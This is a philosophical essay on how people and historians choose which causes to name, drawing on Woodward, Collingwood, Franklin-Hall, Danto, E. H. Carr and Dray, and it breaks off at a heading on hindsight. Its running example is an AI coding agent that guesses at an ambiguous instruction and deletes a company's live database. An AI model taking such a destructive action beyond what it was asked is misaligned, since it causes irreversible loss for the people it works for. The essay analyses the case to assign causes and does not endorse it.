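If a rule about pens can settle who caused a problem, causation may seem to depend on what people happen to permit. Bebb and Beebee develop this worry with a story about a houseplant. Jack promises to water it while his neighbour Jon is on holiday, but he forgets and watches television. The Queen, who has never heard of Jon, also spends the day watching television. The plant dies. It would have lived if Jack had watered it, and it would have lived if the Queen had. People nevertheless say that Jack's failure caused its death and that the Queen's did not. (Woodward retells the story with Jack as the gardener.)

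Suppose instead that the Queen had made the promise. She and Jack could have spent the day the same way, and the plant would have died just as it did, but people would presumably name the Queen as the cause. If people are right in both cases, what caused the death depends on who made a promise. Bebb and Beebee think this is incompatible with the usual egalitarian claim that causation is independent of human interests.

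Frequencies do not remove the difficulty, because whether something is rare depends on the comparison. In their example, Jane eats lunch at her desk nine days out of ten, but today she has accepted an invitation to a café. Her absence is unusual for a weekday but normal for a day when she has accepted an invitation.

One reply draws on Samland and Waldmann's suspicion that participants are really judging accountability. In their story, two assistants sprayed some plants, one with a permitted chemical and the other with a forbidden one, and the combination killed the plants. People who only read the story rated the disobedient assistant higher as a cause. People who saw slides of what happened to plants with neither chemical, with each one alone and with both gave the two assistants similar ratings. The influence of rules may therefore depend on hearing about a case rather than observing it.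 The influence of rarity seems more robust. In Gerstenberg and Icard's experiments with moving balls, which had no story or human agents, people still favoured the rarer cause when both balls got through and the outcome required both.

The wording of the question matters too. In an unpublished study by Buckwalter, a computer deleted some emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. When participants could answer that it happened because both had logged on, more than 90% did. Participants in a study by Clarke and colleagues were less inclined to treat both people as causes. Telling some of them outright that a car crash had many causes did not change the influence of norms. Only 38% of participants agreed even slightly that the driver who had obeyed the traffic lights was one of the causes. An incident form with space for a single cause will probably bring out people's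 preference for naming rule-breakers more strongly than one with space for several.

Woodward's reply does not depend on how these experiments turn out. He thinks the worry arises only if we treat judgements about what caused a particular event as the source of all other causal knowledge. Other causal judgements, such as those about a poison's power to kill, do not vary with what is normal. Even some judgements about particular events are unaffected by norms. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, her throw broke it, whether or not she had permission. Woodward cites unpublished experiments on simulated collisions in which people gave the object that arrived first the maximum rating and the other one zero, however common each was.

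On this view both Jack and the Queen made a difference to the plant. A speaker names Jack to answer a further question, such as whose behaviour it would be best to change, and Jack's promise is an objective fact that bears on the answer. This seems right but incomplete, because "Jack caused the plant's death" does not show which question the speaker has in mind, and Bebb and Beebee's puzzle was about what such sentences ordinarily mean. An investigator can avoid the puzzle by reporting two facts separately: the plant would have lived if either had watered it, and Jack had promised to water it.

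### Whose normality applies to an AI system

Bebb and Beebee imagine scientists on Venus watching a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. Lightning is common on Venus but oxygen is rare, so the scientists say that oxygen caused the fire, while forest rangers on Earth blame the lightning. Bebb and Beebee acknowledge that this example can't be tested. People who read about an AI incident may disagree about its cause for the same reason, since an engineer who works with coding agents every day and a regulator who has never used one have different ideas of what is normal.

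The scores for the database case also depend on which runs are counted. At the company that lost its orders, ambiguous instructions were rare and live credentials were common. Suppose that across all companies using the agent, 90% of runs have ambiguous instructions and 10% have live credentials. The two scores then swap, and the credentials get 0.99, although the deletion is the same. Anyone who calls a cause unusual in a report should therefore state which runs they are comparing it with.

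Factors that never vary are the least likely to be named as causes. Woodward reports that in Cheng and Novick's experiments, people did not judge a factor to be a cause at all if it was always present, as oxygen almost always is on Earth, rather than just usually present. Cheng and Novick explain that people look for what varies with the effect within a set of events suggested by the context. The correlation model gives the same result, because a factor present in every imagined alternative cannot be correlated with anything. The Icard measure still gives such factors a small score. If we extend it to four factors, taking sufficiency as the chance that the other three are present, the missing confirmation step and the training each score 0.09.

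The preference for unusual causes is a serious limitation when the fault lies in something all models share, such as training that never rewards asking a question. Comparing agents would not reveal the fault either. People would get used to agents that guess instead of asking, and would look for the cause of each accident in whatever was unusual that day, even though the accidents still depended on the training.

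One remedy is to compare the agent with something other than an AI system. A careful human engineer given the same ambiguous instruction might well ask which database to clear, so the agent's failure to ask looks abnormal by comparison. But people and models differ in many ways besides their training, so this comparison can suggest that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that the training is responsible.

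A rule can also draw attention to a common fault. If a regulator required agents to get approval before deleting data, a missing confirmation step would be a violation even if every company left it out. Roxborough and Cumby's result suggests that people would then give more weight to the violation than to how common the omission is. So whoever writes the rules for AI systems will probably also influence which causes later investigators name. Where there is no rule yet, a widespread fault is neither unusual nor a violation, so it is easier to overlook.

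An investigator who tests which constant factors a model's behaviour counterfactually depends on will find both the model's training and the electricity supply. Both are present in every run, so frequency gives no reason to name one and leave out the other. The investigator needs another reason to name the training, such as that developers can change how they score the model's attempts, whereas nobody can run the model without electricity.

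## Which causes are useful to name

The experiments with pens and dice show only which causes people do name, but the fact that developers can change a model's training is relevant to which causes people ought to name. Philosophers have proposed several standards for choosing well. An explainer can prefer causes that somebody can control, causes that would have the same effect in other circumstances, or descriptions with the right amount of detail. These standards lead to different answers in the case of the deleted database.

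### Causes that someone can control

Collingwood's *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (2014, first published in 1938) argues that "cause" has three senses. It can mean a motive for a free act, or one natural event that brings about another. The sense that matters here comes from practical fields like medicine and engineering, where a cause is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else. Collingwood thought people would avoid confusion if they spoke of means and ends instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* places him at the start of a line of philosophers who explain causation itself in terms of what one can change by changing something else.

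Kronfeldner (2014), in *How norms make causes*, retells Collingwood's example of a car that fails to climb a hill because a cable has come loose. The hill matters too, since the car would need less power on level ground. The driver can't flatten the hill, but she can reconnect the cable, so the loose cable is the cause worth naming. Collingwood concluded that people who can change different things should name different causes.

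In the modern version of this idea, naming a cause points to the best place to intervene. Woodward illustrates it with a match and some dry leaves. The leaves are usually there anyway, so someone who wants a fire should bring a match. Someone who wants to prevent the fire can remove either, and how often each is present gives no reason to prefer one. Defenders of the idea reply that intervening on the match is better for starting a fire and no worse for preventing one.

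That reply doesn't help the company, which wants to prevent deletions rather than produce them. For prevention, the frequencies don't favour either factor, so the choice has to depend on something else. Woodward mentions how easy a factor is to change. Lightning, for example, is rare, but nobody can do much about it. It also matters how completely the change would work. Suppose again that instructions are ambiguous in 10% of runs and the credentials open the live database in 90%, independently of each other, so that 9% of runs end in a deletion. A writing course that halved the number of ambiguous instructions would reduce the deletion rate to 4.5%. New credentials that opened the live database in only 1% of runs would reduce it to 0.1%. So the credentials are the better place to intervene, although they scored only 0.19 on the Icard measure, against 0.99 for the instruction.

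Woodward finds the same disagreement in the case of a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. Malnutrition is more common than any particular infection, so the infection scores higher on the Icard measure. Suppose that 30% of people are malnourished and that everyone has a 5% chance of catching each of 20 infections, which kill only malnourished people. The infection that killed the patient scores about 0.97 and malnutrition about 0.72. But a perfect vaccine against that infection would lower a malnourished person's chance of catching at least one of the 20 only from 64% to 62%, while enough food would remove the danger of dying from any of them.

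Control is a less definite guide to which cause to name when two parties have different powers. The company can narrow the credentials and add a confirmation step, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer doesn't control which credentials its customers hand out. On Collingwood's principle, the company should name the credentials and the developer should name the training. Both answers are true, as the engineer's and the owner's were. Popa (2016), in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*, reads Collingwood's three senses of "cause" as three types of explanation, which leaves open what causation itself is.

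The principle works badly for people who can change nothing. Collingwood accepted, in a line that Popa quotes, that "for a mere spectator there are no causes". But a customer whose order vanished can reasonably ask why, even if she has no influence over the company or the developer. People also name causes that nobody can control, and ignore some that they could control. For example, nobody names oxygen as the cause of a barn fire, though someone could in principle have kept it out of the barn.

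Kronfeldner replies that people choose which causes to name based more on what they are willing to control than on what they are able to control. In explaining a fire, they leave out oxygen because they want it to stay where it is, and they name the children who were playing with matches because they want the children to stop.

Her main example comes from the history of cancer prevention. From the end of the Second World War until well into the 1980s, regulators treated industry as the cause and set limits on radiation and chemicals. Attention then moved to individuals, both to differences in how well their cells repair damage and to habits they could change, such as eating more vegetables. This happened partly because of new evidence about cell repair, and partly because many of the hazards had become so much a part of modern life that removing them did not seem feasible.

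Similarly, a developer whose customers like an agent that doesn't stop to ask questions may not want to change the training, and will then tend to see the credentials as the cause and the training as a fixed fact. Kronfeldner's account plausibly describes what people do, but willingness to change a factor is a poor standard for choosing which causes to name in an incident report. The writer should ask who could change each factor, what the change would require and what effect it would have, and should include factors that the people responsible for them would rather not change.

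Kronfeldner also points out that naming a cause can change what happens next. If adults discipline the children, matches will start fewer fires. Similarly, a company that always names vague instructions as the cause will probably get fewer of them. The next vague instruction will then look even more unusual, so people will be more likely to name it.

### Causes that would have the same effect elsewhere

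A causal relation is stable to the extent that it would still hold if circumstances changed. Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) describes one form of stability, robust sufficiency, which a cause has to the extent that it would produce the same effect under many different conditions. For example, malnutrition is a robustly sufficient cause of a patient's death when many different infections could have killed that patient.

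The credentials correspond to the malnutrition and the instruction to the infection. Even if the engineer had written more clearly, a typo or a badly labelled folder could have sent the agent to the live database on another day. With narrower credentials, none of these mistakes would have mattered. Robustness in Woodward's sense does not depend on how common the cause is, so malnutrition would be a robust cause of death even in a country where it was rare.

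The best argument for naming stable causes is that people can use them in new situations. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls such causes exportable. Woodward cites experiments by Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, who found that people accept causal claims more readily when the relation is stable. For example, a company whose engineers never write vague instructions can still use the finding that broad credentials turn small mistakes into lost data.

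But which cause is stable depends on which circumstances we choose to vary. If we keep the company the same and vary the mistake, the credentials are the stable cause, because they expose the orders to many different accidents. If we keep the agent the same and vary the customer, the training is the stable cause, because the agent will tend to guess wherever it gets an ambiguous instruction, and a wrong guess will do whatever damage the customer's system allows. The developer and the company therefore have reason to disagree about stability as well as control.

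Stability also doesn't rule out the electricity supply. Without power, no mistake could have deleted the orders, just as none could have with narrower credentials. We have to go back to control to explain why the credentials are worth naming and the electricity isn't.

A decisive coincidence is a harder case for stability. Suppose the instruction was clear and the credentials normally opened only the test copy, but a network fault connected the agent to the live database for two seconds, and its command arrived during that time. If the command had arrived a moment later, the orders would have survived. Few causal relations could be less stable, and the same sequence of events may never happen again.

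The historian E. H. Carr gave little weight to accidental causes because they teach no general lesson. An investigator could leave out the fault for the same reason, but readers would then look for the cause in the engineer's instruction or the agent's reasoning, and there was nothing wrong with either. Woodward's account does not support leaving out the fault, because he says that causes can be more or less robust and that a factor can be a cause without being robust.

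The investigator can also describe the coincidence more generally, by saying that "a network fault can connect test programs to live data without warning." The exact timing won't recur, but many different faults could expose this weakness. The report needs the specific description to explain this loss and the general one to inform readers at other companies. The general description identifies a more stable cause only because it leaves out the two seconds, so stability depends partly on how much detail the explainer gives.

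### The right amount of detail

In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a test for how detailed a stated cause should be. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things, and that pecks at a scarlet triangle. It seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect when it is specific enough to produce the effect and no more specific.

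Under this test, the description of a proposed cause has too much detail if something less specific would have been enough to produce the effect, as with "scarlet". It has too little if the effect required something more specific, as with "coloured", because the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle.

An explanation of the deletion is proportional if it includes the details that made a difference and leaves out those that didn't. A list of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, has too much detail, since a tiny change to one weight would almost certainly have made no difference. "The agent was a language model" has too little, because a model with different training would have asked which environment the engineer meant. "The agent tended to guess when an instruction was ambiguous" comes much closer to being proportional.

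Naming this tendency is a less detailed way of describing the weights. The training came earlier and produced both the weights and the tendency, so the two explanations differ in how far back they go as well as in how much detail they give. Someone could just as well describe the training in great detail, listing every task and score.

Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), gives a procedure for finding what made a difference to an event. As Franklin-Hall describes it, the explainer begins with a very detailed model of everything that influenced the event, from which it follows that the event occurred. They remove a detail, or make it less precise, and check whether the event still follows. If it does, the detail made no difference. They continue until they can't remove anything more without losing the result, and whatever is left made a difference.

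An explanation of the deletion would leave out the colour of the engineer's keyboard. It would replace the agent's exact password with "a password that opened the live database", and the exact weights with a range of possible weights that would all have led to the same command. (Some researchers do something similar inside a model, removing parts to find out which ones a particular output needs.) But an explainer who removes too much detail will end up with a circular explanation, such as that the agent deleted the database because it had the kind of weights that make agents delete databases.

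Franklin-Hall adopts a restriction, modelled on one of Strevens's, to rule out artificial "either-or" causes. If a description covers two cases, one must be able to change gradually into the other without passing through a case that the description excludes. This may be a problem for explanations of AI systems, because two networks can behave alike although their weights are very different. If every gradual path between them passes through networks that behave differently, the restriction would rule out a single description of both, such as "tended to guess".

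Strevens's procedure doesn't choose among joint factors. All four factors in the database case remain, and so does the electricity, because the deletion doesn't follow without them. To shorten the list, Strevens lets the explainer take some facts for granted, and he calls these facts a framework. If the question is why the agent deleted the orders given that it had live credentials, the credentials are no longer part of the answer. Franklin-Hall objects that Strevens doesn't say which facts people should take for granted, which is what most needs explaining.

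Her own account, causal economy, uses one rule to choose both the factors and the level of detail. An explanation should provide as much stability as possible with as little content as possible. The rule works in five steps.

1. Start with the complete physical story of what influenced the event.
2. Produce many shorter candidates by leaving influences out or describing them less precisely, for example by replacing "35 miles per hour" with "over 30".
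3. Work out the cost of each candidate, which is the number of ways the world might have been that it rules out.
4. Work out what each candidate delivers. Imagine many small changes to the world at some earlier time, and count how many of the altered worlds still contain the event. Then put the candidate's factors back wherever the changes removed them, and count again. The increase is the candidate's stability boost.
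5. Choose the candidate with the highest ratio of boost to cost. Several may tie.

Suppose there are 100 altered worlds. The instruction is ambiguous in 10 of them, the credentials open the live database in 90, and both are true in 9. The other two factors are always present, so the agent deletes the orders in those 9 worlds.

| Factor put back in every world | Worlds with a deletion | Stability boost |
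|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | 90 | 81 |
| Live credentials | 10 | 1 |
| Both | 100 | 91 |

If each factor takes the same amount of information to cite, citing both takes twice as much as citing the instruction alone and delivers only slightly more, so the better explanation cites only the instruction. Franklin-Hall reasons the same way about a forest fire, where the cigarette provides a large boost and the oxygen provides very little, because it would have been there anyway. The oxygen leak in Hart and Honoré's factory would provide a large boost. She argues that the difference between the two fires is real and not only a difference in what people expect. Her account also fits the way biologists explain a turtle's sex by the temperature of its egg and a mammal's by its chromosomes, although both depend on genes and environment.

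The company should therefore name the instruction if it follows causal economy, and the credentials if it follows control or robust sufficiency. The answers differ because Woodward and Franklin-Hall use stability differently. Woodward asks whether broad credentials would lead to a loss under many conditions. Franklin-Hall also requires that the cause could easily have been absent, and the credentials don't meet this requirement because they had been in place for months.

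Surprisingly, under her rule the weights and the training both provide almost no boost if the altered worlds diverge from ours on the morning of the deletion, since the company would have been using the same model in nearly all of them. The training provides a boost only if the worlds diverge before the developer decided how to score the model's attempts. The rule also counts heavily against a list of weights, because the list rules out every other combination of what may be billions of numbers. Franklin-Hall allows that larger changes can make stable factors relevant, and she takes no position on whether there is an objectively correct set of altered worlds.

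For most readers, the sentence about training is still the better explanation. A manager or regulator could ask the developer to reward the model for asking questions, but could do nothing with a list of weights. But the sentence is much harder to check than the list, and an engineer who wants to correct the model without retraining it would need to know about some of the weights.

### Whether any standard comes first

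Even the fixed order that seems most defensible, removing irrelevant detail first and then choosing among the remaining factors, can leave out something a reader needs. The reason for starting with detail is that irrelevant detail gets in the way whatever the reader wants to know. But the agent's exact password made no difference to the deletion, so Yablo and Strevens would both leave it out, even though the administrator who has to cancel that password needs to know what it was.

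When the aim is prevention, there is a good case for prioritizing causes that people can control. Woodward thinks choosing causes by where to intervene has a clearer justification than the Icard measure and is arguably more general. But an insurer deciding whether a policy for network faults covers the loss needs to know about the two-second fault, even if nobody could have prevented it.

Causal economy is the most serious attempt to select causes without appealing to a purpose, because it weighs content against stability by a single rule. Franklin-Hall tests it on an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which an angry driver speeds along a wet road, hits a bump and spins into a barn. A policeman might name the speed, a psychologist the anger and an engineer the wet road. None of these factors would have made the crash likely without the others, so causal economy requires a complete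 explanation to cite them together. Franklin-Hall accepts that in practice people often give only part of this explanation, and that their circumstances determine which part. The same would apply to an AI incident that needed several unusual factors.

A writer can prefer one factor to another without knowing the reader's purpose if the first does at least as well by every standard and better by at least one. But the instruction and the credentials each do better than the other by some standard, so choosing between them requires a purpose. A company that wants to prevent another loss should start with the factors it can change, prefer those that could contribute to the widest range of accidents, and describe them in enough detail for somebody to change them. A company that followed these steps would name the credentials, and a developer would name the training.

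## How historians choose causes for a narrative

The company with the deleted database wants to prevent another loss, so it names a cause that helps it do that. But nobody can prevent the Thirty Years War, and people read histories of it for many reasons. Historians usually present causes in a narrative, an account that connects events in order from beginning to end. Philosophers of history disagree about whether the events determine which causes belong in a narrative, or whether the historian's values and choice of plot do.

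### What a perfect record would leave out

In 1962 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and immediately writes it all down. Historians with access to this record would still have to do more than copy from it. When Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's officials out of a castle window in 1618, the Chronicler could have described their fall perfectly, but could not have written "the Thirty Years War began in 1618", because nobody knew yet how long the fighting would last.

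In Danto's terms, a narrative sentence describes an event by referring to later events. *What did Danto show?* gives another of his examples, the birth of Isaac Newton, which the Chronicler could record only as one more birth. The record contains the events that historians will later care about, but nothing in it distinguishes them from the others. Historians pick out the events in Prague because of what followed. So historians still have to select from a complete record, and people living at the time can't make the selection in advance.

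Danto argued that to describe an event completely, we would have to place it in all the right stories, including stories that depend on a future we don't know. He concluded that the way historians organize events into narratives contains "an inexpungeable subjective factor".

*What did Danto show?* accepts most of this analysis but denies that it makes history special. When a biological population splits in two, nobody can tell for many generations whether a new species has begun. New concepts can also change what an event explains. In 1831, for example, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley without noticing the glacial marks all around them. Darwin later wrote that the valley's history was as plain to see as that of a burnt-down house.

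When historians criticize people for missing something, it matters whether anyone could have noticed it at the time. In the two scientific examples, nobody could have identified the new species when the population split, because its existence still depended on later events. But the evidence of glaciers was already in the valley, and somebody with the right concept could have recognized it.

Danto's conclusion also seems too strong. Historians choose to write about the Thirty Years War, but by 1648 it was a fact that the war had lasted thirty years. They can also collect evidence about whether it would have happened without the events in Prague. Later events change which causes are worth naming, but historians don't decide what those causes led to.

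### Robinson's cigarettes

E. H. Carr thought historians should select causes from which people can learn something. His best-known example is a road accident, which 6KBW's *Causation and Cleopatra's Nose* retells. Jones is driving home from a party where he has drunk more than usual, and his brakes are defective. At a blind bend, he hits and kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes.

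In *What Is History*, Carr imagines two distinguished gentlemen interrupting an inquiry into the accident. They insist that Robinson's desire for cigarettes caused his death, because he would not have crossed the road without it. Carr admits that this is true and "perfectly logical", but he would still show them out.

Carr calls the drink, the brakes and the blind corner real or rational causes, and the desire for cigarettes an accidental one. His test is whether naming the cause serves some purpose. Less drunk driving, stricter brake checks or better roads might reduce road deaths, but it makes no sense to expect that stopping people from smoking would. Rational causes also apply to other countries and periods, so people can draw lessons from them. Carr's criterion therefore combines Collingwood's practical sense of cause with something like stability.

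Carr accepts that accidents such as Cleopatra's beauty and Lenin's early death affected history, but he thinks that historians cannot generalise from them. Generals, for example, do not usually lose battles because they are infatuated with queens.

*History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr* defends the distinction without relying on anyone's purpose. There are more actual and possible situations in which a drunk driver kills someone who doesn't want cigarettes than in which a desire for cigarettes leads to a death without a drunk driver. Drunk driving therefore has a more invariant connection with death, whether or not anyone wants to prevent such deaths.

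A more general description can turn an accidental cause into a rational one, as with the two-second network fault. If the only shop open at night is across the road, we can describe Robinson's errand as "people have to cross at a blind corner to reach the shop", which would justify building a safer crossing. Carr thinks historians should arrange causes in a hierarchy, but his test doesn't rank the drink, the brakes and the corner.

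Richard Evans, a historian of Germany, objects in *The Two Faces of E.H. Carr* to the idea that historians should care about causes only so far as they help to make future policy. Carr's own explanation of the Soviet power struggles of the 1920s supports this objection. Carr attributes the struggles to disputes over industrialization and grain, and to the ambitions of rival leaders. But a reader who wants to know why those leaders were competing for the succession then, and not ten years later, needs to know that Lenin had fallen ill and died, even if that offers no lesson for policy.

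The philosopher Michael Oakeshott accused Carr of deciding what history meant before studying it. *Causes, Events and Evidence* calls this a charge of "Whiggism", the distortion of the past for the purposes of the present. Carr can reply that present concerns determine only which questions historians ask, and that evidence determines the answers. This is a good reply for the road accident, because nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, but it is less convincing for a revolution, where readers disagree about which ends are desirable. *Notorious E. H. Carr* concludes that historians have to argue for the ends their explanations serve, rather than only predict that future generations will share them.

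Carr was also inconsistent about counterfactuals. He dismissed the "might-have-beens" of history as a parlour game, and the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that studying them was essential to the historian's work. Carr's own example supports Trevor-Roper, because the claims that Robinson would have lived if the brakes had been better, or if he had not run out of cigarettes, are both might-have-beens.

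### Moral judgement and the American Civil War

Carr let values decide which ends an explanation should serve. The philosopher William Dray went further and argued that moral judgements can be part of the claim that one thing caused another. In *Some causal accounts of the American Civil War* (1962), he examined a dispute that had lasted about a century.

Some historians attributed the American Civil War to a conspiracy, either by slaveholders or by their Northern opponents. Others, such as Charles Beard, thought that two incompatible economic systems had made conflict more or less unavoidable. From the 1930s the revisionists, including James Randall and Avery Craven, argued that the war could have been avoided and blamed it on fanatical agitators and incompetent politicians.

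These historians agreed about many of the events, but they disagreed partly about what people ought to have done. A historian who thinks responsible leaders should have compromised over slavery sees the abolitionists' campaign as a disturbance that led to war. A historian who thinks nobody should have tolerated slavery sees the campaign as a reasonable response and the defence of slavery as the cause.

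Arthur Schlesinger Jr. took the second position against the revisionists in *The Causes of the Civil War*. He argued that a society closed in defence of evil institutions creates moral differences too deep for compromise. In such cases, he wrote, moral judgement becomes "an indispensable factor in the historical understanding".

The start of the American Civil War shows how a moral judgement can enter a causal claim. In April 1861 Abraham Lincoln announced that he was sending supplies to Fort Sumter, a federal fort in the harbour of Charleston, South Carolina. Confederate forces bombarded it before the supplies arrived. The bombardment depended on both Lincoln's expedition and the Confederate order to fire. Someone who says Lincoln forced the Confederates to act must think they had no acceptable alternative, and whether they had one depends on whether they had any right to the fort. Someone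 who thinks the fort belonged to the United States will say the Confederates started the war.

Dray argued that even a careful historian, not just a biased one, needs a moral judgement to decide whether one side acted freely or merely reacted. *Causal Explanation and Moral Judgement* (2011), which combines Dray's arguments with those of the French historian Paul Veyne, agrees that moral judgements sometimes get into causal explanations but doubts that concepts like activity and passivity are the reason.

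Readers can often separate the claim about dependence in a disputed explanation from the moral claim. They can accept that the Confederates would not have fired that week without the expedition and still deny that Lincoln had every right to send it, or the reverse. The revisionists also needed a factual premise, that some compromise could have prevented the war. If the two sides would have rejected any such compromise, that premise is false, whatever a historian thinks of slavery.

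But Dray seems right about the short form, "X caused the war", which doesn't show how much of the claim is moral judgement. Moral judgement also affects what historians compare the war with. The revisionists compared it with peace, but the available peace would have left about four million people in slavery. A historian who compares the war with a peaceful end to slavery is asking a different question, and the agitators are a much less plausible answer to it.

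### Measuring how much a cause mattered

Historians often say that one cause mattered more than another. If they could measure this objectively, they would need moral judgements less when choosing between causes. The philosopher Raymond Martin proposed comparing what would have happened without each cause. Roughly, the more important cause is the one whose absence would have changed the event more.

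If Lincoln had lost the election of 1860, a similar war might well have broken out after a later election. It is hard to see how anything like the Civil War could have happened without slavery. So by Martin's test, slavery was a more important cause than Lincoln's victory, even though the war that began in 1861 may have depended on both.

The historian A. H. M. Jones used a comparison of this kind to explain the fall of the western Roman Empire. The eastern half shared most of the west's internal weaknesses but was less exposed to invasion, and it survived. Jones concluded that invasion was the main cause of the west's fall. His answer may explain why the west fell and the east did not, but, like any answer to a contrastive question, it doesn't show that the shared weaknesses mattered little.

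Robert Northcott, in *Weighted Explanations in History* (2008), developed a measure that makes the comparison explicit. In simplified form,

strength of a cause = outcome with the cause − outcome with a chosen alternative,

with the other causes held fixed. An invented famine shows how this works, and what happens when causes interact.

| Drought | War | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 1,000 |
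| no | yes | 2,000 |
| yes | yes | 10,000 |

In the actual famine, a drought and a war together killed 10,000 people. Without the drought 2,000 would have died, so the drought's strength is 8,000 deaths. Without the war 1,000 would have died, so the war's strength is 9,000. A historian can truthfully say that 80% of the deaths depended on the drought and that 90% depended on the war.

These figures add up to 17,000, although only 10,000 people died. The drought alone would have killed 1,000 people and the war alone 2,000. The other 7,000 deaths required both, perhaps because soldiers blocked the roads needed to bring grain to the hungry. More research could explain how this happened, but it couldn't divide the 7,000 deaths between the two causes.

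Northcott does not consider interaction a special problem, because each cause still has a definite strength. He accepts that several causes can each be responsible for most of an effect. This is correct, but a reader who learns that 80% of the deaths depended on the drought is likely to assume that everything else accounts for only 20%. A historian who gives percentages should therefore explain that they can add up to more than 100%.

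The ranking also depends on the chosen alternative. Compared with no war, the war is a stronger cause than the drought. But suppose a shorter war during the same drought would have killed 7,000 people. Compared with that alternative, the actual war has a strength of only 3,000, and the drought ranks first. Northcott's measure separates the choice of alternatives, which depends on the historian's interests, from the part of the judgement that depends on the facts. If two causes were each necessary for an event to happen at all, the measure gives them equal strength. Martin's test may then break the tie, but only if historians agree on what makes another event "closer" to the real one.

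### Who supplies the plot

The historian Cushing Strout doubted that measurement could settle disputes about fundamental causes. In *Causation and the American Civil War. Two Appraisals*, he suggests that calling something the "fundamental cause" of a war means observing, in retrospect, that it is central to some story about the war. If he is right, historians choose the main cause when they choose which story to tell.

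The philosopher Louis Mink argued that nobody can find the right story in the past, because stories are something people tell, not something they live. He used the name "Universal History" for the assumption that the past already contains a single untold story. One reason to doubt this assumption is that narratives don't combine as lists do. We can join two accurate lists of battles into a longer one, but we can't simply join a history that describes a war as the birth of a nation to one that describes the same war as the ruin of a people, because the events have different roles in each.

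Hayden White described several plots that historians use, including romance, tragedy, comedy and satire. He thought that the events do not require a historian to choose any particular one. In *Analysing Historical Narratives*, Lorenz, Berger and Brauch describe how greatly the debate about narrative grew after White's *Metahistory* appeared in 1973.

Cronon, an environmental historian, tested these ideas on his own field in *A Place for Stories* (1992). He compared two 1979 histories of the Dust Bowl, the drought and dust storms that devastated farms on the southern Great Plains of the United States in the 1930s. Paul Bonnifield wrote about resourceful people who overcame a natural disaster. Donald Worster argued that a capitalist culture brought the disaster on itself by ploughing up fragile grassland for profit.

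Cronon observed that two competent historians, Bonnifield and Worster, used much the same evidence and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Their plots also give the causes different roles. For Bonnifield, the drought creates the problem and the farmers respond to it. For Worster, droughts are normal on the Plains, and farming turns one of them into a catastrophe. Stewart (2023), in *Narrative, Place, and Environmental Justice*, calls Cronon's essay a foundational work of early environmental history.

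Part of this disagreement can be tested. If Worster is right, the same drought would have produced much less dust had farmers ploughed less of the grassland, and historians can check this against earlier droughts or land that stayed under grass. Such evidence could not show whether readers should admire the farmers who stayed, but the answers to the factual and moral questions may affect each other. Kearns discusses Cronon and Worster in *The Virtuous Circle of Facts and Values in the New Western History* and argues that facts and values in this kind of writing should reinforce each other.

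### Whether narratives can be true

The philosopher Noël Carroll replied to White that an account can be selective without being invented. He thought White assumed that a true account must copy the past completely, a standard no description could meet. A history of the Dust Bowl can leave out nearly everything that happened in the 1930s and still correctly trace how ploughing contributed to the dust.

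David Carr, another philosopher, argued that people understand their actions as stories even while they are acting. A farmer who ploughs, sows and waits for the harvest, for example, already sees these activities as a beginning, middle and end. On this view, historians continue a way of organizing events that people already use.

David Carr's argument works best for events that followed somebody's plan. Nobody planned the dust storms, and nobody in Prague in 1618 thought of that year as the start of a thirty-year war. Carroll's argument covers these cases too, because a cause can have effects that nobody intended. But it supports only the causal claims in a narrative, such as the claim that ploughing produced dust, and not the judgement that the history of the Plains is a tragedy.

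Roth (2020), in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*, accepts that historians construct their narratives and argues that the narratives can explain events anyway. He defends "historical irrealism", the view that there is no single fixed history but several pasts. On his account, a narrative explanation has four features:

- It explains an event described by one of Danto's narrative sentences.
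- There is no standard description of that event that every historian must use.
- The event, so described, can't be detached from the narrative that explains it.
- Different narratives don't add up to one complete history.

Roth thinks evidence still limits what historians can write, although it can be compatible with competing explanations. He expects judgements about many histories to depend less on the facts than on how the historian has framed them. In later work with John Beatty, he argues that narratives are especially valuable when only later events give an earlier event its causal role.

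*What did Danto show?* replies that other theories of explanation can handle such cases. Woodward's theory, for example, can count the events in Prague as a cause of the Thirty Years War, as long as somebody applies it after the war. The historian's choice of variables and contrasts then plays the role that Roth gives to the narrative. According to *Acts, Events, and Stories. On the History of Danto's Compatibilist Narrativism*, Danto himself considered narrative explanations logically compatible with explanations that rely on laws.

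Roth is right that nobody can ask why the Thirty Years War began without first treating the fighting from 1618 to 1648 as one war. But it doesn't seem to follow that there are several pasts. A historian who describes one war and a historian who describes several can still agree about which campaigns led to which treaties. Irrealism is harder to accept because a new description can't change what those treaties depended on.

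### How historians criticize an omission

Even historians who believe they construct their plots object to some of their colleagues' omissions. Cronon thought readers would rightly distrust a history of continuous progress on the Great Plains that never mentioned the Dust Bowl. Every sentence in it might be true, but the Dust Bowl counts against its main claim. A history of Kansas schools makes no such claim, so it could reasonably cover the Dust Bowl in a sentence.

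Where a narrative begins can also hide a cause. A history that begins with settlers arriving on empty land leaves out the Native peoples who had lived there. Their removal helped make the settlement possible, so omitting it is a more serious fault than neglecting an interesting subject. Including it also makes the history harder to tell as a simple story of progress.

Historians also object to uneven treatment. If speeches by abolitionists and by defenders of slavery both made voters angrier, a historian who names only the abolitionists' speeches as a cause needs to give a reason. The reason may be moral, as Dray thought, but readers can't judge it unless the historian states it.

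Carr's two gentlemen also object to an omission. Their objection fails in an inquiry into road safety, but Robinson's family could fairly raise it, since they might ask why he was on the road at all that night.

### Hindsight

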